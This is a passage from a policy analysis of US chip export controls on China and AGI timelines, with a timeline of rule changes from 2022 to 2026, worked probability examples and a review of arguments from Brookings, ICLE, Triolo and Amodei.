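The new evidence is much less informative about China. Suppose an official had given superintelligence a 50% chance, hard catch-up 50% and Chinese racing 30%, and treated all three as independent. World One would have started at 7.5% and World Two at 17.5%. If the new evidence is twice as likely where superintelligence is coming, World One rises to 10% and World Two to about 23%. World Two, where America has room to slow down, therefore gains more percentage points than World One, which might need an emergency project. This would change if Chinese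 leaders drew the same conclusion about the pace of AI and decided to race.

The assessment also bears on how easily rivals could catch up. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks rivals could use some of what it has learned, which strengthens the case for protecting research methods as well as model weights.

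Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare. In the running example, the time for a useful response is 15 months, from December 2026 to March 2028. At twice the pace, the example's 24 months become 12, and those 15 months become seven and a half. A data centre that took 20 months, like the first building at Horinger, would open five months too late even at the original pace.

Because AGI could arrive early, measures that take only months deserve higher priority. They include basic security for model weights, more government testers, manual fallbacks for essential services and the paperwork for an emergency project. New power lines are still worth building, but they may not be ready if AGI arrives early. AI adoption at home and sales abroad become somewhat less important, since they matter most if AI is bounded. Ordinary cyber and disease defences keep the same priority because they are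 worth their cost at any pace of AI progress.

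## Chip export controls as a hedge

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. The controls are a hedge because American companies lose sales now so that China will have less computing power if it turns out to be racing to build AGI. They are among the most disputed measures in American AI policy because they may push China to make its own chips and compete harder.

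### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first controls covered chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the H800, a chip with slower connections, for Chinese customers. When the Biden administration changed the limits to cover that chip too, Nvidia designed the weaker H20. Washington has changed its policy often since then.

| Date | What the US government did | Direction |
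|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Changed the limits to cover the H800 | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Added more machines, memory chips and Chinese companies | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would repeal the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
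| July 2025 | Agreed to allow H20 sales again | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extended restrictions to firms that blacklisted companies own | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspended that extension for a year | Looser |
| December 2025 | Agreed to license the H200, a stronger chip | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

Few of these changes followed news about China's intent. The suspension of 10 November 2025 was part of a trade truce (Federal Register, 2025). The H200 licences came with commercial terms. China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers bought, and the US government would take 25% of the price (Brookings, *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, 2026).

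The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said it was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold equals about 760 H100s, less than 1% of the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

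Washington still licenses H200 sales to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It does not allow sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Congress wants to put a similar ban into law. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported in December that the House had added three bills to the annual defence bill. One would bar sales of chips as good as Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) describes Senate proposals, including tracking chips after sale and making the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on chipmaking machines.

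#### Controls on models

The government has also tried to control AI models themselves. The Diffusion Rule created a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, according to its abstract in the Federal Register. The administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule deleted the category.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted AI models directly, ordering Anthropic not to let any foreign citizen, anywhere in the world, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, according to the Chinese news site iFeng. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* reports that the department allowed some trusted American organisations to use the models again two weeks later and withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security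 risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious use.

The order was easy to undo because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled.

### What Washington can and cannot undo

Restricting chip sales first and relaxing later seems better than the reverse, because a government can lift a ban in a day but cannot recall a chip after the sale. Suppose a year of chip sales earns America 1 point and does 10 points of damage if China is racing. America should then stop selling if the chance that China is racing is above 10%.

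But a ban also strengthens Huawei, and Washington cannot undo that. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which spends the money on better chips, and its factories and engineers will remain after the ban ends. If a year's ban does 2 points of lasting damage this way, the threshold rises from 10% to 30%.

Chips sold to China lose their value quickly, but a chip industry built in response to a ban can last for decades. Selling is therefore the more dangerous mistake if superintelligence arrives soon, and a ban may be the worse one if it does not.

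Selling chips also preserves an option, because if China depends on American chips, America can cut it off later. If Chinese purchases doubled every year, a ban that began one year before the decisive moment would still deny China half the chips it would otherwise have had, and a ban that began two years before would deny it three quarters. This plan requires good warning, and it fails if China expects the ban and prepares for it, which China has good reason to do after four years of controls.

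Renting chips to Chinese customers is easier to reverse than selling them, because a data centre's owner can cut off a customer the same day, though the customer keeps any model it has already trained. The US now restricts large rentals but still licenses H200 sales. If reversibility is the main concern, sales should be restricted more tightly than rentals. One argument for the rental rule is that some overseas data centres may have served as cover for smuggling. American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, diverted Nvidia chips to China.

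### How far China can replace American chips

China was working on its own advanced chips before the controls began. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an issue brief by the International Center for Law & Economics, cites evidence that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was selling chips made with a fairly advanced 7-nanometre process by July 2022. China has kept working on its own chips since Washington relaxed the rules, and Bessent said in November that it had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may buy. Only the extra effort that the controls caused should count against them, and nobody has measured it.

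Chinese developers can now use Huawei's chips for serious AI work. Brookings reports that Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese hardware. TechNode reported in December 2026 that DeepSeek was using Huawei's latest chips for a substantial share of one model's live traffic (*DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). Training a model is harder than running one, so GLM-5 is the stronger evidence that China can do without Nvidia.

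The controls have also taught Chinese engineers to use scarce chips well. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication between chips, which made up for some of the speed Nvidia had removed. The engineers would keep that knowledge if the US lifted the controls, although gaining it took time they could have spent on other work.

China's main problem is making enough chips. ICLE cites an estimate that SMIC could make only tens of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned, because it could not buy enough of the right machines. That figure is from 2024, but Epoch AI still expects Huawei's output in 2028 to be about a tenth of Nvidia's, even with a great deal of smuggled memory.

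Smuggling may have supplied more computing power than any Chinese data centre built with Huawei's chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, that is about a million H100s, or some 13 times the capacity of Horinger. The estimate may be too high, but even half that amount would mean the controls have failed to prevent large-scale smuggling.

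China has already decided not to depend on American chips, and lifting the ban is unlikely to reverse that decision. Another year of controls would therefore probably do less lasting damage than the first year did. An official who thinks the 2022 controls were a mistake could still reasonably keep them.

### Four cases

The value of the export controls depends on whether China is pursuing AGI and on how soon superintelligence arrives. Its arrival is "near" if it comes before China can make enough good chips of its own.

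| | Superintelligence near | Superintelligence far |
|---|---|---|
| **China racing** | **Gain:** China has fewer chips when they matter most, and America has more time for safety work. **Cost:** lost sales; more theft and smuggling; a stronger motive for sabotage or a move against Taiwan. | **Gain:** China's army and industry have less AI for some years. **Cost:** China has time to build its own chips, and America loses both the market and the power to cut off supply. |
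| **China not racing** | **Gain:** if China changes its mind, it starts with few chips. **Cost:** the controls may provoke the race they are meant to guard against, and make safety talks harder. | **Gain:** very little. **Cost:** lost sales, Chinese retaliation and a stronger Chinese chip industry. |

The controls do best in the top left cell and worst in the bottom right. The other two are closer, and the result in the bottom left depends mostly on how China reacts.

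The running example gives a rough threshold for the left-hand column. Suppose the controls raise America's chance of being first by ten percentage points whenever China is trying to build AGI. With a first-mover advantage of 60 points, that is a benefit of 6 points, whether China is at baseline or accelerating. If the controls' downsides amount to 3 points, they are worthwhile when the chance that China is pursuing AGI at all is above one half. How fast China is going therefore hardly affects the case for chip controls, although it is the most important question for racing.

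If chip export controls are worth nothing when superintelligence is far off, the probability that China is pursuing AGI has to be multiplied by the probability that superintelligence is near. Someone who puts these at 80% and 60% gets 48%, which is just too low to justify the controls.

### What each side assumes

Brookings argues for loosening the controls. Strict controls made sense, it says, when superintelligence seemed a few years away, because delaying China briefly could have given America a permanent advantage. If progress has slowed, the controls mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones. The reasoning is sound, but the essay appeared in February 2026 and relied on the claim that scaling had "hit a wall". METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is strong evidence against that claim.

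The argument also assumes that China will buy American chips if it can. If it won't, loosening the controls earns little money and does little to slow Huawei. A ban would likewise give up little revenue and do little to help Huawei, so China's reluctance to buy weakens the case on both sides.

ICLE explains how forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive lead to policies on chip controls, without taking a side. If transformative AI is two or three years away, China can't replace American chips in time. If it is ten or more years away, China probably can. Suppose China would match American chips in 15 years if it could keep buying them and in ten if it couldn't. Controls would leave China short of chips for the first ten years. For the next five, America would lack the power to cut China off that it would have had without controls. After that, controls would make little difference.

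So officials need to forecast both AI progress and Chinese chipmaking to settle the matter. ICLE's two scenarios also leave out uncertainty about China's intent, since both assume that China wants as much computing power as it can get. The brief barely covers the possibility that China would have bought chips mainly to run its factories.

ICLE warns that the controls may also weaken one of China's reasons not to attack Taiwan. A war would cut off any chips China buys from Taiwan's TSMC, so China has less to lose if the controls already block those purchases. This assumes that chips weigh heavily in China's decision about Taiwan, which many China specialists would doubt.

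Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, makes the broadest criticism of the controls in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He puts the cost to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and points to China's retaliatory limits on rare earths and other minerals. He says that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military links, and that the controls have blocked the cooperation that AI safety requires. Worst of all, in his view, the fear that the first country to reach AGI will dominate has become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

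Triolo's case depends on the claim that China would have been much less of a rival if America had left it alone. Beijing's interest in AGI predates the controls, so they cannot have created it, but they may have strengthened it. In the running example, if there is an 80% chance that China is already pursuing AGI, the controls are worth having unless there is more than a 37.5% chance that they would lead China to pursue AGI when it otherwise would not. If the chance that China is already pursuing AGI is 60%, that limit falls to about 6%. Triolo's objection is therefore strongest for people who already doubt that China wants AGI.

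He is also inconsistent about timing. He calls the arrival of AGI speculative when he discusses the benefits of the controls, but he fears that China might move against Taiwan if American companies came close to AGI. The controls would also matter if AGI were near enough to start a war over.

The best case for strict controls, summarised by ICLE, comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In early 2025 he expected that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that even if China copied or stole such a system, it would need a large number of chips to use it across its economy and armed forces. The chip analyst Dylan Patel adds that training a model achieves almost nothing until someone runs it on a large scale. DeepSeek's founder has supported the case from the Chinese side, saying that the company's problem was the chip bans and never money.

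This argument holds up well under uncertainty about China's intent, because China needs chips as much to copy American AI later as to race now. It depends much more on timing. If the most powerful systems arrive after Huawei has caught up, China will no longer be short of chips. Amodei also has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors. Triolo recalls that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

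Jake Sullivan said of the decision to sell H200s, "We are literally handing away our advantage." That is true if limited access to American chips is what keeps China behind. But in the framework he developed with Feldman, the value of tight controls depends on which of eight possible worlds America is in, so his certainty about the H200 implies that he is quite confident about which world that is.

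### Controls that change with the evidence

The case for the controls depends more on timing than on China's intent, so officials should adjust them mainly in response to news about AI progress and Chinese chipmaking. The responses below are judgments.

| What officials learn | Finished chips and rentals | Chipmaking machines |
|---|---|---|
| AI research keeps speeding up for another year | Tighten | Keep |
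| China gathers its chips under one programme | Tighten at once, starting with rentals | Tighten |
| Progress at the frontier stalls for two years | Allow chips one generation behind the best | Keep |
| Huawei can meet most Chinese demand | Loosen, since a ban denies China little | Keep only if Huawei still needs them |
| China accepts inspections of its largest data centres | Loosen step by step in return | Loosen last |

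Controls on chipmaking machines should be steadier than controls on chips. A machine sold to China can make chips for many years, so selling one is harder to undo than selling a batch of H200s. The technology writer Ben Thompson, whom ICLE cites, would keep strict controls on machines and drop those on finished chips. Chinese companies would then have less reason to buy from Huawei, and Huawei would find it harder to improve. This plan is good if superintelligence is far away, but if it is near, China would get the chips at the worst time.

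In late 2026 the evidence favours tight controls on the best chips, because AI research is speeding up and Huawei is still far behind. BIS could use its new licences to allow rentals of moderate amounts of computing power in data centres that identify their customers and let inspectors in. American companies would then keep some of the revenue, and Washington could still cut off supply. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, and licensed rentals could recover some of it.

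#### Whether reversals destroy the value of the controls

Frequent policy changes undermine loosening export controls more than tightening them. Permission to buy chips is useful only if Chinese buyers expect it to last, whereas a ban denies them chips from the day it begins, whatever they think of it, unless they have stockpiled.

Suppose a Chinese company is planning for the next three years. If it moves to Huawei's chips now, it loses 35 points of value, including the loss of performance. If it stays with Nvidia, it loses nothing unless America imposes a new ban, which would force it to move in a hurry and lose 50 points. It should therefore stay if the chance of a ban within three years is below 70% (35/50). If it expects a 10% chance of a ban each year, the three-year chance is 27% and it stays. At 35% a year, the three-year chance is about 73% and it moves to Huawei, even though Nvidia's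 chips are still legal and better.

The US government stopped H20 sales and then allowed them again within three months, so Chinese companies have good reason to choose the higher figure. The option to loosen the controls has therefore lost much of its value, and it loses more with each further reversal.

Reversals also weaken enforcement and give allies less reason to cooperate. The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months after the government announced its repeal, and Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that companies had to weigh for themselves the risks of complying or not. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, made 29% of its sales in China in 2023, and the Dutch government has little reason to give up that business for a policy that Washington may drop in the next trade deal.

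Changes that follow published conditions would do less damage, because Chinese buyers and Dutch officials could anticipate them. For example, a rule that always allowed chips one generation behind the best would permit sales of better chips as technology improved, without a new decision each time. The proposed 18-month ban on Blackwell-class chips would also be predictable, but it would prevent the president from offering those chips in return for inspections until mid-2028.
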